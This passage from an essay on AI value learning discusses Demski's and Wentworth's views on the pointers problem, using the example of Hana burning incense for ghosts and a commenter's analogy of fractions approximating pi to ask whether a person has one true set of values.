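An AI that uses its own probability would need to know which version is correct. If it thinks there is a 0.01 chance of ghosts, it calculates a loss of 0.5 units for the version that starts at 0.9 and a gain of about 3.4 for the version that starts at 0.5, so it burns incense only for the second. An AI that starts from Hana's prior and updates it on the evidence would do the same thing for both. This gives Demski another reason to want an AI to learn people's priors along with their utility functions, and it fits his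 general doubts about drawing a sharp line between beliefs and values.

However, the AI still has to find out whether Hana likes the smell of incense, because if she does, she would keep burning it even after she stopped believing in ghosts.

### Whether there is one right answer

A commenter on Wentworth's essay doubted that people have a unique set of true values for an AI to find, and compared the search to looking for the true fraction for π. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but neither is the true one. There are similarly many ways to describe a person, and each gives a somewhat different account of what that person wants. On this view, designers can only ask an AI to model people well and satisfy the values in its model. The commenter found this partly reassuring, because people also have preferences about how others should model them, such as which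 of their habits to treat as biases.

Wentworth replied that a system can have many descriptions and still have definite values. If he programmed a utility function into a robot, someone could describe the robot as circuits or as code and might infer different goals from each description. But "the utility function I programmed into the robot" would still refer to one thing. He accepted that people may have no preference between some options, but thought this did not change the pointers problem, because one can treat such a person as a group of agents who each have complete preferences, and the problem arises for each agent.

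The comparison with π is awkward for the commenter, because all the fractions approximate one definite number. But somebody wrote the utility function of Wentworth's robot and can say which one they mean, whereas nobody wrote Hana's. There may never have been a fact about how much of her pleasure in her evenings with incense came from the smell and how much from the thought of the ghosts.

In that case, the AI could not work out how to divide the 10 units from any amount of data about those evenings. It could still buy one more packet after she stopped believing in ghosts, and let her see whether she wanted to light it.
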